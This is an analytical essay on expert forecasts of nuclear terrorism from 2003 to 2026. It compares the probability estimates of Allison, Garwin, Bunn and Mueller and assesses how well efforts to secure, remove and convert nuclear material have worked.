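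Other specialists were worried too. Early in 2005 the journalist Steve Coll asked a group of about 60 nuclear weapons scientists and terrorism experts whether the chance of a nuclear attack on American soil was negligible, meaning less than 5 percent over several decades. Three or four raised their hands. But everyone answered in front of colleagues, which may have affected their answers, and those who kept their hands down could have put the risk well above 5 percent and still far below Allison's estimate.

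### Garwin and the Graham-Talent commission

Richard Garwin, a physicist who helped design the hydrogen bomb, gave the highest estimate by a well-known expert. In March 2007 he told Congress that a nuclear explosion in an American or European city had "maybe 20 percent per year probability". When a congressman asked him to repeat the figure, he said that he did not mean a dirty bomb and that the risk "could be 10 percent". The arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis quoted the testimony in Arms Control Wonk's *Dick & Matt on the P(Terror Farm)* (2007) and calculated that a risk of 20 percent a year comes to nearly 90 percent over ten years and 99 percent over twenty. Lewis thought this "a bit much", and would have put the annual risk at about a tenth of Garwin's figure because weapons-usable material is hard to get.

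Garwin's estimate is easier to test than Allison's because it is higher. If the risk was a constant 20 percent a year, the chance of ten years without an attack was 11 percent, compared with 49 percent under Allison's forecast. Even at 10 percent a year, the chance was 35 percent.

In December 2008 the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, appointed by Congress, issued a broader forecast in *World at Risk*. Former senators Bob Graham, a Democrat, and Jim Talent, a Republican, were its chairman and vice-chairman, and Allison was one of its nine members. The report opens with the judgment that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency". The commissioners thought terrorists were more likely to obtain and use a biological weapon than a nuclear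 one.

Graham left out the condition when he presented the findings to reporters, as Kelemen (2008) recorded for American public radio. The commissioners had studied only nuclear and biological weapons, which could kill the most people. But nine days after the report's date, Graham and Talent (2008) told the Senate in *Statement of Senator Bob Graham, Chairman, and Senator Jim Talent, Vice-Chairman* that the forecast also covered chemical and radiological weapons.

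It is unclear how large an attack had to be to count. Commissioner Henry Sokolski said in an interview that the forecast rested on a government estimate in which the attack could be a single letter that killed one or a few people. He called a nuclear attack "extremely unlikely", according to the Arms Control Association. Graham defended the broad definition by noting that the 2001 anthrax letters killed five people but cost billions of dollars. The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) still called the forecast a "unanimous threat assessment" in its follow-up report and did not mention Sokolski's doubts.

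The commissioners gave no separate figure for a nuclear attack, but their wording implies a rough upper limit. If the total risk was 51 percent, the nuclear and biological risks were independent, and the biological risk was larger, then the nuclear risk was below 30 percent. Including chemical and radiological weapons would probably lower it further. It is therefore wrong to cite the commission as having predicted nuclear terrorism by 2013.

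### The forecasts compared

The table converts each probability into an annual one by reversing the earlier calculation. If *P* is the chance of at least one attack in *n* years, the annual probability is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*), again assuming the same risk every year.

| Forecaster and date | Event and place | Deadline | Stated probability | Condition | Equivalent annual probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
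| US report sent under Negroponte, April 2003 | Attempted al-Qaeda attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; no place given | April 2005 | "High" | None | Cannot be calculated | No nuclear attack; a failed attempt with another weapon would have counted |
| Perry, August 2004 | Nuclear terrorist strike; no place given | About 2010 | 50% | None reported | 10.9% | No attack |
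| Allison's book, 2004 | Nuclear terrorist attack on America; later restated as anywhere | 2014 | More likely than not (51%) | Governments stay on their current path | 6.9% | No attack |
| Allison's bets | Act of nuclear terrorism; no place given | 31 December 2014 | 51% | None | 6.9% | Allison lost |
| Lugar survey, 2005 | Nuclear attack by anyone, anywhere | 2015 | Mean 29.2%, median 20% | None | 3.4% (mean), 2.2% (median) | No attack |
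| Garwin, March 2007 | Nuclear explosion in an American or European city | One year, also given as a yearly rate | 20%, possibly 10% | None | 20%, possibly 10% | No attack |
| Graham-Talent commission, December 2008 | Terrorist use of any weapon of mass destruction, anywhere | End of 2013 | More likely than not | Unless the world acts urgently | About 13%, for all such weapons together | No nuclear or mass-casualty biological attack; a small attack might have counted |

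For nuclear attacks alone, the annual probability estimates range from about 2 to 20 percent. Even the lowest, the Lugar median, includes attacks by governments. Allison's forecast, the best known, falls in the middle of this range. In 2008 Allison wrote that Perry thought this forecast was too low.

### What the forecasts rested on

None of the forecasts in the table came from a calculation that others could check. Allison described his as a judgment. In the book he asked who could carry out an attack, with what, where they could get it, when, and how they could bring it to America. He found a plausible answer to each question, which shows that an attack was possible but not how likely it was, because a group must succeed at every stage. Allison then wondered why an attack had not already happened and concluded that America was "living on borrowed time", though he might instead have asked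 whether one of the stages was harder than he thought.

The forecasters had good evidence of al-Qaeda's intent. In 1998 Osama bin Laden called obtaining weapons of mass destruction a religious duty. A few months after the September 2001 attacks, his spokesman claimed a right to kill four million Americans, which Allison pointed out would take about 1,400 attacks of the same size. In 2008 Charles Allen, a senior intelligence official at the Department of Homeland Security, told senators that al-Qaeda wanted a nuclear weapon to use rather than keep. But Graham and Talent reported that al-Qaeda, the only group thought to be planning a nuclear attack on the United States, probably had neither the material nor the expertise. They feared it might quickly gain both by recruiting one or two people with the right access and knowledge.

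The forecasters also had reason to worry about poorly guarded material. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Probability of a Nuclear Attack by Terrorists Has Increased, Warns Council Report* (2006) summarises a 2006 study in which Charles Ferguson, who had coauthored *The Four Faces of Nuclear Terrorism*, wrote that the threat had "never been greater". About half of Russia's weapons-usable material was in the 20 percent of facilities that still needed security improvements. More than a hundred civilian sites around the world held highly enriched uranium. Allison also worried about Pakistan, which by his count had 50 bombs and material for another 50. Assassins had nearly killed Pakistan's president twice in a year, and Allison doubted that the weapons were better protected than the president was.

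Ferguson argued that the risk had risen because threats of retaliation do not deter terrorists who have no territory to lose. This is a reason to expect that a group with a bomb would use it, but it has no bearing on whether the group could get one. The experts in Lugar's survey were divided on how terrorists might do so, with 55 percent saying they were more likely to build a weapon and 45 percent saying they were more likely to acquire a finished one.

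The surprise of the September 2001 attacks also shaped the forecasts. Terrorists had done something most analysts had not imagined, and afterwards officials were reluctant to rule anything out. In October 2001 the CIA's director told President George W. Bush that an agent code-named Dragon Fire had reported a small stolen nuclear bomb in New York. By Allison's account, Cheney, now vice-president, left Washington with several hundred officials, and experts searched New York for radiation. They decided the report was probably wrong. For Allison, the lesson was that nobody had been able to dismiss it in advance. That was a sound reason to search the city, but the report may still have been very unlikely to be true.

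The fear of a second wave of attacks turned out to be exaggerated. In July 2007 American intelligence agencies said they had found only a handful of people in the United States with ties to al-Qaeda's leaders, compared with the thousands that officials had spoken of in 2002. Any forecaster who had assumed a large network was already in place probably overestimated the chance of a nuclear attack too.

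### Reasons to sound the alarm

Several of the forecasters openly wanted to change policy. At a meeting in the summer before Allison's talk, Perry asked what could be done to "awaken the public" and make the government act. Allison told his audience that he hoped the book would help. He had not originally planned to give a ten-year estimate, which is now the best-known number in the debate. He added it partly because referees who read the manuscript told him that officials in Washington would want to know how likely an attack was now, since they care most about disasters that might happen while they are in office.

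The Graham-Talent commissioners wrote that they wanted neither to frighten nor to reassure Americans, and that their purpose was to call for urgent action. They hoped to break a pattern in which commissions explain after a disaster what the government should have done. After September 2001, an official who ignored a real threat could expect far more blame than one who raised a false alarm. Jane Harman, who chaired a House subcommittee on terrorism risk, responded to the commission's forecast by saying it was time to "retire the fear card".

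Some of the experts also had a professional interest in the subject. In Lugar's survey, 66 of 84 respondents said their country spent too little on preventing the spread of weapons, and none said it spent too much. More than a quarter named the programme that Lugar had helped to found, or one of its aims, as the top priority. These answers show that hardly anyone in the group would have had reason to argue that the problem was exaggerated. They don't prove bias, because people who believe a danger is serious will want more spending on it.

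Newspapers sometimes added their own exaggeration. In June 2003 the *Washington Times* ran the headline "CIA says al Qaeda ready to use nukes". Levi (2003) replied in *Heightening Fear of Terrorism* that al-Qaeda had no nuclear weapons as far as anyone knew, and that getting one would be by far the hardest part of an attack.

A forecaster with a motive to sound the alarm can still be sincere. Allison bet his own money, and Buffett refused to let his companies insure against nuclear terrorism, which may have cost them business. Buffett's refusal is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks, though, because an insurer may also refuse to cover an unlikely event if the risk is impossible to price and the loss could ruin the company.

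Allison's main defence is that the exact odds don't matter much. In 2018 he admitted that he might have "slipped from analysis to advocacy", but argued that the case for action was the same whether the risk was 51 percent or 15. He reasoned that a threat is its likelihood multiplied by its consequences, and that the consequences would be enormous while the remedies were cheap. His figures support this across a wide range of odds. In his 2008 article he cited a RAND estimate that a nuclear explosion at the port of Long Beach in California would cost the world economy more than $3 trillion. At a risk of 1 percent a year, the expected loss is $30 billion a year, which equals the full cost of the programme he had proposed in 1995. If the programme removed the risk, it would pay for itself in one year at those odds, or in ten years if the risk were 0.1 percent a year.

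The defence justifies the policy but not the forecast. If a 15 percent risk would justify the same measures, the need for those measures is not evidence that the risk was 51 percent. The odds also matter to the policy if they are low enough. At one chance in a million a year, the expected loss from the same explosion would be about $3 million a year, and a $30 billion programme would be hard to justify on those grounds.

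## 2006 to 2010: Sceptics and modellers dispute the odds

Unlike earlier forecasters, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller explained how they calculated their odds. In 2006 Bunn, a colleague of Allison's at Harvard, published a model with an illustrative result of a 29 percent chance of nuclear terrorism over ten years. Mueller, a political scientist, argued in 2008, and at greater length in *Atomic Obsession*, that a terrorist group trying to build and explode a nuclear bomb would have less than one chance in a million of succeeding, and more realistically about one in 3.5 billion.

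Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, give the range of expert estimates as one in three billion to more than one in two per year. This range mixes units, because Mueller's figure is the chance per attempt and Allison's "more likely than not" covers a decade. Converted to a yearly rate, Allison's forecast is about 7 percent. Mueller's lower figure is about one in 5.8 billion a year if groups make six attempts in ten years, as Bunn assumed. Allison's figure is still 400 million times Mueller's. Most of this gap comes from multiplying many uncertain numbers, which turns moderate disagreements about each step into an enormous one about the result.

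### Mueller's twenty tasks

Writers who feared an attack usually took the steps one at a time and argued that each was "not impossible". Mueller objected that a group has to complete every step, and that its chance of doing so shrinks quickly as the number of steps grows. He listed 20 tasks for the plot that most experts considered most likely, in which a group steals highly enriched uranium with insiders' help and builds its own bomb.

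The first five tasks cover the theft. The group must find a poorly guarded source, enter the area unnoticed, corrupt several insiders, keep them loyal, and obtain enough genuine uranium. It must then move the uranium across the country and over a border, perhaps with the police in pursuit. Eight tasks concern a secret workshop, which needs special equipment, precise blueprints and a highly skilled, completely loyal team. In the last five, the group must smuggle a device weighing a ton or more into the target country and set it off without having tested it.

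If the chance of success at each task is one half, the chance of completing all 20 is (1/2)^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. If it is one third, the chance of completing them all falls to 1 in 3,486,784,401. Mueller thought one half was absurdly generous to the terrorists and one third somewhat more realistic, though he called the exercise tentative and perhaps only illustrative.

Mueller also answered the argument that the attacks of September 2001 had seemed just as unlikely beforehand. Those attacks required 19 loyal men with simple weapons, four of them with basic flight training, and a few hours of concentrated work. The hijackers never had to trust criminals, and airline policy at the time was to cooperate with hijackers. Even so, they failed with the fourth plane. A nuclear plot, he argued, would take months or years and depend on many outsiders, any of whom could demand more money or go to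 the police. The analysts Peter Zimmerman and Jeffrey Lewis had put the cost of such a plot at $10 million. Mueller thought the bribes alone could easily be ten times that.

### How far the assumptions drive the result

The overall chance of success depends heavily on the chance at each task. At 80 percent per task, a group completes all 20 tasks about 1.2 percent of the time, and at 90 percent about 12 percent of the time. Raising the chance per task from 50 to 90 percent makes overall success more than 100,000 times as likely. Nobody has measured these chances, and even the closest comparisons give different figures. Mueller cited estimates that 35 to 70 percent of the cocaine sent from South America fails to arrive. Allison cited figures that put seizures at only 13 percent of the cocaine passing through Mexico.

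Multiplying the chances of success at each task is correct only if each one is the chance for a group that has already completed the earlier tasks. Such groups are likely to be unusually capable, so they should do better than average at the next task too. Suppose half of all attempts come from excellent groups that succeed at each task nine times in ten, and half from incompetent groups that succeed one time in ten. The average chance at any task is one half, as in Mueller's generous case. But the excellent groups finish all 20 tasks 12 percent of the time, so the overall chance is about 6 percent instead of one in a million. Even if only one attempt in a hundred came from an excellent group, the overall chance would be about one in 800.

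Mueller anticipated this objection. He had tried to choose effectively independent tasks, and pointed out that equipping a workshop is a different job from recruiting scientists. He conceded some overlap but thought that even a thousandfold correction to his lower figure would leave odds of one in 3.5 million. The example above shows that the correction could be much larger. Some of his tasks also overlap heavily. In four of them, the group must avoid suspicion over its equipment, prevent leaks from the team, hide the workshop from the police, and hide it from the neighbours. At one half each, the chance of all four would be 1 in 16 if they were independent, but a group with a very good hiding place would probably manage them all.

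None of this shows that excellent groups exist. Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists and still failed to get any bomb material.

Mueller calculated that even if groups made 100 separate attempts, with a 50 percent chance of success at each of the 20 tasks, the chance of at least one attempt succeeding would be only about one in 10,000. He thought a dozen attempts more realistic, and expected each failure to reveal a weakness that governments could repair. But a group can also retry a single task, for example by approaching another insider after the first one refuses. Three tries at every task would raise the chance of completing each one from 50 to 87.5 percent, and the chance of completing all 20 to about 7 percent. The 7 percent figure is an upper limit, because more than half of Mueller's tasks involve secrecy or loyalty, and a group that fails at one of those may not get a second try.

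The length of the list is partly a matter of choice. Mueller said he could have made it longer, for example by dividing his fifth task into three. Splitting every task in two and keeping each chance at one half would have lowered the odds of the same plot from one in a million to one in a trillion. Merging the original tasks into ten would have given one in 1,024. Brian Jenkins used only three barriers at one half each and got 12.5 percent. Splitting a task should raise the chance for each part, so if a task has a 50 percent chance, each half should have about 71 percent. An analyst who keeps the same chance for every task can get almost any answer by changing the number of tasks.

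### Bunn's model

*A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn 2006) used far fewer steps. Bunn assumed that two groups both wanted a nuclear bomb and had some chance of getting one. He gave each a 30 percent chance per year of making a serious attempt to acquire a weapon or material, which comes to 0.6 attempts a year, or six in a decade. He then divided the attempts among four routes.

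| Route | Share of attempts | Chance that the attempt succeeds | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft with help from insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Purchase on the black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Supply by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| All routes | 100% | | 20% |

One attempt in five therefore succeeds in acquiring a weapon or material. Bunn gave a group that had got this far a 40 percent chance of turning what it had into a working bomb, and then a 70 percent chance of delivering and exploding it. The chance that an attempt ends in an explosion is

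0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056

or 5.6 percent. With six attempts, the chance of at least one explosion in ten years is

1 − (1 − 0.056)^6 = 0.29

which is about 3.4 percent a year. Bunn put the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, so the expected loss was $1.17 trillion per decade. He called the inputs "one plausible estimate" and invited readers who disagreed to substitute their own.

The next table does this for one input at a time, cutting each in half and leaving the others alone.

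| Input cut in half | Chance of an attack in ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 29.2% |
| Number of groups, or how often each one tries | 15.9% |
| Chance of making a working bomb, or of delivering it | 15.7% |
| Success of theft with insiders | 23.4% |
| Success of black-market purchases | 25.4% |
| Success of theft by outsiders | 26.7% |
| Success in persuading a state | 28.6% |

In Bunn's model, the stages that every plot must pass through affect the risk most. Each route to the material matters less because the group has three others. Bunn also tried larger changes. Halving both the chance of success on every route and the chance of making a bomb would cut the ten-year risk to 8 percent. If better security halved the chance of success for both kinds of theft, reduced black-market success by 40 percent and deterred a fifth of attempts, the risk would be 14 percent.

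Another of Bunn's examples contains a mistake. He considered a counterterrorism campaign that eliminates 20 percent of the groups and makes the rest 40 percent less likely to succeed, and found that it would cut the ten-year risk from 29 to 9.4 percent. But he used the annual risk of 3.4 percent when he should have used the 5.6 percent chance per attempt. With the correct figure, the risk falls to about 15 percent, so the campaign would halve the risk rather than reduce it threefold, as he wrote.

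Bunn acknowledged that the evidence for his inputs was thin. He knew of three to six acquisition attempts in the previous 15 years. If there were no others, each group had a 10 to 20 percent chance of trying in a given year. He used 30 percent to allow for undetected attempts. The lower rates would have given a ten-year risk of 11 to 21 percent, so up to about two thirds of his result depends on attempts for which there is no record. The chances of success had even less support, because none of the known thefts had involved terrorists or a real buyer. Bunn admitted that a 20 percent chance of success for black-market purchases might look too high.

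### Would a state hand over a bomb?

President George W. Bush said in 2001 that hostile states were the most likely source of nuclear weapons for terrorists. In Bunn's example, they are the least likely of the four sources. A government that gave terrorists a bomb would be handing its greatest military power to people it could not control, and if an attack were traced back to it, retaliation would almost certainly destroy that government.

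Mueller's *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2010, argues that a terrorist group given a bomb by a state might use it on a target the state did not approve of, possibly even the state itself. Foreign intelligence might also have infiltrated the group. Mueller quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling, who thought nuclear weapons "would be too precious to give away or to sell" because their value to a country like Iran lies in deterring attack.

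These arguments depend on the government expecting to survive. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies agreed that Saddam Hussein was unlikely to sponsor an unconventional attack on the United States unless his regime was about to fall or he wanted revenge for an invasion. Threatening to overthrow a nuclear-armed government could therefore make a transfer more likely. In Bunn's model, though, the state route contributes so little that a large error in his 5 percent estimate would not change the overall picture. If half of all requests to states succeeded, the ten-year risk would rise from 29 to about 40 percent.

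### Levi's case for imperfect defences

Mueller drew on the work of Michael Levi, who had studied the same obstacles and come to a less dismissive conclusion. In *On Nuclear Terrorism*, Levi (2007) proposed combining the guarding of material with police work, intelligence, border controls, diplomacy and military action, so that a plot's chances of failing would compound. He summed up the idea as "Murphy's Law of Nuclear Terrorism", meaning that what can go wrong might go wrong. Potter, who co-wrote *The Four Faces of Nuclear Terrorism*, praised Levi for neither hyping the threat nor discounting it in a review titled *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*.

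The arithmetic is the same as Mueller's, with more modest numbers. If a plot faces ten barriers and each stops only one attempt in five, the chance of getting past all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. Although each barrier would look like a failure if judged alone, together they stop almost nine plots in ten, and a group that knew the odds might not start. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Launch*, Levi warned that people without a realistic picture of a plot "obsess over worst-case scenarios, and demand perfect defenses".

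Levi was nevertheless wary of quantifying the whole problem, and rightly so, because his barriers can overlap just as Mueller's tasks do. A group skilled enough to evade one police force may also evade the next, so ten overlapping barriers will stop fewer plots than calculated.

Bunn had less faith in the later barriers and wanted governments to concentrate on guarding the material at its source, because stolen material is so hard to find. His formula does not favour that stage, since halving the chance of delivery reduces the risk exactly as much as halving the chance of success on all four routes to the material.

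### Allison's reply and the cost of worst-case policy

Allison (2009), in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, answered Mueller on motive, material, construction and delivery. On motive, he noted that Jenkins had written in 1975 that terrorists wanted many people watching, not many people dead, but had decided by 2006 that many wanted both. On material, he cited the CIA director Porter Goss, who told senators in 2005 that enough Russian material was unaccounted for to make a weapon. He also described Oleg Khinsagov, a Russian arrested in Georgia in 2006 with 100 grams of highly enriched uranium, who claimed to have kilograms more. Neither Goss's testimony nor Khinsagov's claim shows that enough material for a bomb had left Russian control, because poor records can make material look missing when it is not, and a seller has reason to exaggerate his stock.

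Experts disagreed about how hard it was to build a bomb. The weapons designer Theodore Taylor called it very easy for anyone who had the material. Allison also reported that American weapons laboratories, at the request of Senator Joe Biden, had built a simple device from parts that anyone could buy legally. Mueller quoted two senior physicists at Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, who thought a group without state support could hardly do it. He also quoted Stephen Younger, a former head of weapons research at Los Alamos, who called the idea "farfetched at best". The laboratories' experiment shows that the parts are available, but it offers little evidence on whether less experienced people could assemble them in hiding.

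On delivery, Allison pointed out that a television crew had twice shipped a 6.8-kilogram cylinder of depleted uranium through American ports. Officials selected the shipment for inspection both times and missed the cylinder. This is good evidence that border checks were weak, although Mueller could reply that a group with a single bomb, unlike a smuggler with many loads, would fail if one shipment were caught.

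Allison also said that Mueller misunderstood risk assessment in his 20-step calculation. He argued that some of the tasks come before any attempt to acquire material, so the chance that a group making an attempt has completed them is 100 percent. That is true if an attempt begins with the theft, but fewer groups would then count as making an attempt, so the annual risk would be unchanged. Allison considered other tasks unnecessary, such as placing a skilled team in the target country in advance.

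His best objection was to Mueller's assumption that the authorities would notice the theft and hunt for the uranium. Nobody had reported the seized material missing in any of 18 documented cases. If nobody is looking for the thieves, several of the tasks become easier. A bomb's worth of uranium would be harder to overlook than the small amounts in those cases. Still, Mueller evidently saw the problem, because he wanted a reliable inventory of bomb material almost as much as better locks.

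Allison supported his own odds by citing Garwin, Perry, the Lugar survey, the Graham-Talent commission and Bunn's model, among others. These sources were less independent than they appear, because Allison had taken part in both the survey and the commission. He also noted that Bunn's 29 percent was identical to the survey's average, but Bunn had called this a coincidence.

He then argued again that the exact odds hardly matter, saying that the difference between a 1 percent and a 20 percent chance was "relatively insignificant" for policy. The former CIA officer Mowatt-Larssen (2010), in *Proliferation and Terrorism*, went further and wanted to deny terrorists any possibility of success, "however remote it might seem". That rule sets no limit on what governments should spend or risk. Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*,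 quote a 2005 paper in which Edieal Pinker took the opposite view, calling it meaningless to weigh the costs and benefits of a defence without estimating how likely the attack is.

Mueller replied that people already ignore some possible catastrophes. Hardly anyone in the United States worries, for example, that British submarines could kill millions of Americans at any time. He suggested that a risk of one in a million per attempt might be low enough to accept too. He also argued that policies based on the worst case had done great harm. In Issues in Science and Technology, he wrote that the sanctions on Iraq and the later war, both meant to keep Saddam Hussein from getting nuclear weapons, had each probably killed more people than the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which by his count killed about 103,000 within four months.

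Allison called the Iraq war a terrible blunder but denied that fear of nuclear weapons had caused it. He pointed out that Bush had attacked the only country in his "axis of evil" without a serious nuclear programme. But Bunn had written in 2006 that the fear of hostile states arming terrorists was fundamental to the case for the war. If Bunn was right, Mueller can count at least some of the war's cost as a result of that fear. This is an argument against invading countries, but it doesn't weaken the case for guarding uranium.

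The two sides largely agreed on guarding uranium. Mueller supported American spending to secure Russian stocks, which he thought desirable and fairly cheap, and he wanted more research on tracing the origin of bomb material. He disputed the urgency and objected to the expensive or violent measures that people used it to justify.

They also argued over President John F. Kennedy's 1963 warning that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Mueller treated it as a typical false alarm. Allison replied that the warning had led to the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and that only eight or nine countries had them four decades later, which would make the forecast self-defeating. The low number also fits Mueller's view that most countries had not acquired the weapons because they were costly and of little use, and might well have gone without them even if there had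 been no treaty.

### What the models are good for

Downes and Hobbs, researchers at King's College London, concluded that no numerical estimate of the risk of nuclear terrorism means very much. They borrowed the term "virtual risk" from the geographer John Adams for a danger with too little data to support a probability. Their standard example is an invasion by hostile aliens. Insurers can estimate the risk from young drivers because they have records of many accidents. No such records exist for nuclear terrorist attacks, so analysts have to rely on judgment, and they have nothing similar enough to calibrate it against.

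That comparison is too harsh, since there have been known acquisition attempts and seizures of material, while there is no known evidence of aliens. But the models are hard to check. A quiet decade is almost equally probable whether the ten-year risk is 1 percent or one in a million, so it does little to help anyone choose between them. Even if the ten-year risk were known, analysts could not work out the inputs from it. Six attempts with a 5.6 percent chance each produce about the same risk as 34 attempts with a 1 percent chance each, although the first would suggest a few dangerous groups and the second many weak ones.

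Downes and Hobbs also criticised the structure of the models. Mueller and Bunn both used a form of event tree, a method engineers use to estimate how often a nuclear reactor might fail. Terrorists, unlike reactor parts, adapt to defences. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell and other attacks, such as hostage-taking, increased.

In Bunn's model, if governments halve the success rate of insider theft and groups carry on as before, the ten-year risk falls from 29.2 to 23.4 percent. If the groups switch to outsider theft or the black market, which now offer better odds, the risk falls only to 25.4 percent, and about a third of the benefit is lost. A good model would predict the switch, but Bunn, who recognised the problem, had to enter each route's share of attempts by hand. Downes and Hobbs cite a US National Research Council study of bioterrorism that made the same criticism,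 arguing that terrorists' choices should be a result of the analysis and not one of its assumptions.

Downes and Hobbs still saw two uses for such models. Writing down each assumption forces analysts to think through a plot step by step, and comparing their assumptions shows where they disagree. They recommended that groups of experts do this together, then study the disputed parts separately, using whatever method suits each. For instance, research on other illegal markets might help estimate a group's chances of buying uranium.

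Mueller and Bunn both treated stolen material as the key to the problem, but their calculations differ most over what a group could do once it had the uranium, and above all over whether a small team could build a bomb without anyone noticing. At one half per task, Mueller's five theft tasks have a combined chance of about 3 percent, while Bunn's figure for acquiring a weapon or material is 20 percent, about six times higher. For everything after the theft, Mueller's remaining 15 tasks give 1 in 32,768, while Bunn's two stages give 28 percent, about 9,000 times higher. Mueller thought the chance of success at several of the theft tasks was much lower than one half, so he disagreed with Bunn about theft more than these figures show.

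## 2004 to 2026: What security measures achieved and what the breaches show

While Bunn and Mueller disagreed about how likely nuclear terrorism was, governments were already paying for better protection of nuclear material, which both men supported. Allison recalls that George W. Bush and John Kerry agreed in their first debate of the 2004 election that nuclear terrorism was the most serious threat to American security. Over the next twelve years, the United States and its partners improved security for uranium and plutonium, removed these materials from more than a dozen countries, and converted research reactors to safer fuel. They also installed radiation detectors at ports and killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders.

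These measures work at different stages of a plot. Guards and accurate records make material harder to steal and a theft easier to notice. Removing all the material from a site leaves nothing there to steal. Detectors and police can catch stolen material while it is being moved, and counterterrorism can break up a group before it acts.

### Guarding, removing and converting

In 2005 Bush and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, launched an initiative in Bratislava that strengthened physical security at Russian nuclear sites. The international treaty on protecting nuclear material had required protection only during international transport, although the material spends most of its time in storage. An amendment that took effect in 2016 extended the treaty to domestic storage and use.

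Rules like these still had gaps. In 2016, according to Bunn and colleagues, 15 of the 23 states with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material had no published requirement for their nuclear facilities to guard against cyberattack. A hacker working with a thief might be able to switch off a site's alarms, unlock its doors or alter its inventory records.

The largest reduction by weight came from the US-Russian Megatons to Megawatts programme. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024) describes how the programme turned 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium into ordinary reactor fuel. At 25 kilograms a bomb, that was enough for 20,000 bombs.

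Removals from smaller holders have involved much less material. NNSA, the US agency that runs this work, reports that it has removed or confirmed the disposition of more than 7,350 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium since 1996 (NNSA, 2026). *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (IPFM, 2026), from an independent panel of experts, estimates that 1,810 metric tons remained worldwide at the start of 2025, about 250 times as much. But weight is a poor measure of risk. Civilian research sites are often less well guarded than military ones, so a few kilograms at a university could be a better target than tons at a weapons plant.

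Conversion means redesigning a reactor to run on low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used in a bomb. Allison counts more than 50 civilian reactors converted or shut down between 2004 and 2018. A converted reactor no longer needs deliveries of bomb material, but its old fuel stays at the site until someone removes it. If the fuel is removed but the reactor is not converted, the reactor will need new deliveries of highly enriched uranium.

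As a later barrier, the United States installed 1,300 radiation detectors at its ports after 2001. But a smuggler could avoid the ports, and the detectors could miss highly enriched uranium because it is only weakly radioactive and easy to shield.

### The Nuclear Security Summits

Barack Obama read Allison's 2004 book as a senator and toured Russian nuclear sites with Lugar in 2005. As president, he began the Nuclear Security Summits, four meetings held from 2010 to 2016 that brought together leaders from more than 50 countries. Each leader was expected to announce something, so the summits served as deadlines. This is some evidence that Allison's warning led to action, as it must have done to count as a self-defeating forecast, although Allison is not a neutral witness to his own book's influence.

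The number of states holding weapons-usable material fell quickly in those years. The table combines Allison's figures with those of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which counts only states with at least a kilogram.

| Year | States | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 52 | Allison |
| 2009 | 38 | Allison |
| 2012 | 32 | NTI |
| 2014 | 25 | NTI |
| 2016 | 24 | Allison |
| 2023 | 22 | NTI |
| 2026 | 22 | NTI |

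The figures for 2012 and 2014 come from NTI's *For Professors*, and the 2023 count comes from its *Falling Short in a Dangerous World* (2023). NTI's website still listed 22 in 2026. Allison does not state a minimum quantity, so the two series may not match exactly.

By Allison's figures, 14 states gave up their material in the 18 years to 2009 and another 14 in the seven years to 2016. Only two have done so since. The timing suggests that the summits helped, but they don't explain all of the change in pace. Removals take years to arrange, so some were probably under way before 2010. The willing states also went first, so progress would have slowed after 2016 even if the summits had continued. Of the 22 states left, nine have nuclear weapons and will not give up their material to prevent theft.

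States without nuclear weapons own about 4 metric tons of highly enriched uranium and 47 of separated plutonium, which together make up less than 3 percent of the world's stock. Japan owns most of that plutonium. States with nuclear weapons own the rest of the stock and are not offering to give up most of it, so preventing its theft depends on guards and record-keeping.

### The Ukrainian case

Ukraine sent its last Soviet warheads to Russia in 1996, but its research institutes kept their highly enriched uranium. By Allison's account, the country still had enough for about 15 bombs in 2010, at sites including Sevastopol in Crimea and Kharkiv in the north-east. Before the first Nuclear Security Summit that year, the Obama administration singled out this stock and used inducements and pressure to persuade President Viktor Yanukovych to give it up. At the second summit, in 2012, Yanukovych announced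 that all of it had left the country.

Two years later Yanukovych fled to Russia after mass protests. Russian forces seized Crimea, including Sevastopol, and armed groups took over government buildings in eastern Ukraine. Allison argues that if the uranium had still been there, those groups would have had the means to make nuclear bombs, or could have sold a bomb core on the black market.

Allison's claim here is too strong. Sevastopol passed to Russia, which already had hundreds of tons of bomb material. In Kharkiv, pro-Russian protesters occupied the regional government building only briefly, and the city stayed under Ukrainian control. A group would still have had to break into an institute, find the right material and build a weapon from it. In Bunn's model, a group that had the material had only a 40 percent chance of making a working bomb.

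The case is nevertheless the best evidence that removal reduces exposure. Guards protect material only as long as somebody pays and commands them, and in 2010 hardly anyone expected the Ukrainian state to lose control of part of its territory within four years. Removing the uranium meant that nobody had to rely on those guards. In 2022, Russian shelling damaged the physics institute in Kharkiv that had held some of the uranium.

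### Al-Qaeda after 2001

The American campaign against al-Qaeda reduced the number of people who might attempt a nuclear attack. The invasion of Afghanistan destroyed the group's headquarters and training camps. American and Pakistani agents captured Khalid Sheikh Mohammed in 2003, and American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011 and Ayman al-Zawahiri in 2022. Allison believes that the surviving leaders spent most of their time trying to stay alive. But as of 2018, Abdel Aziz al-Masri, who had led al-Qaeda's nuclear programme, was still missing.

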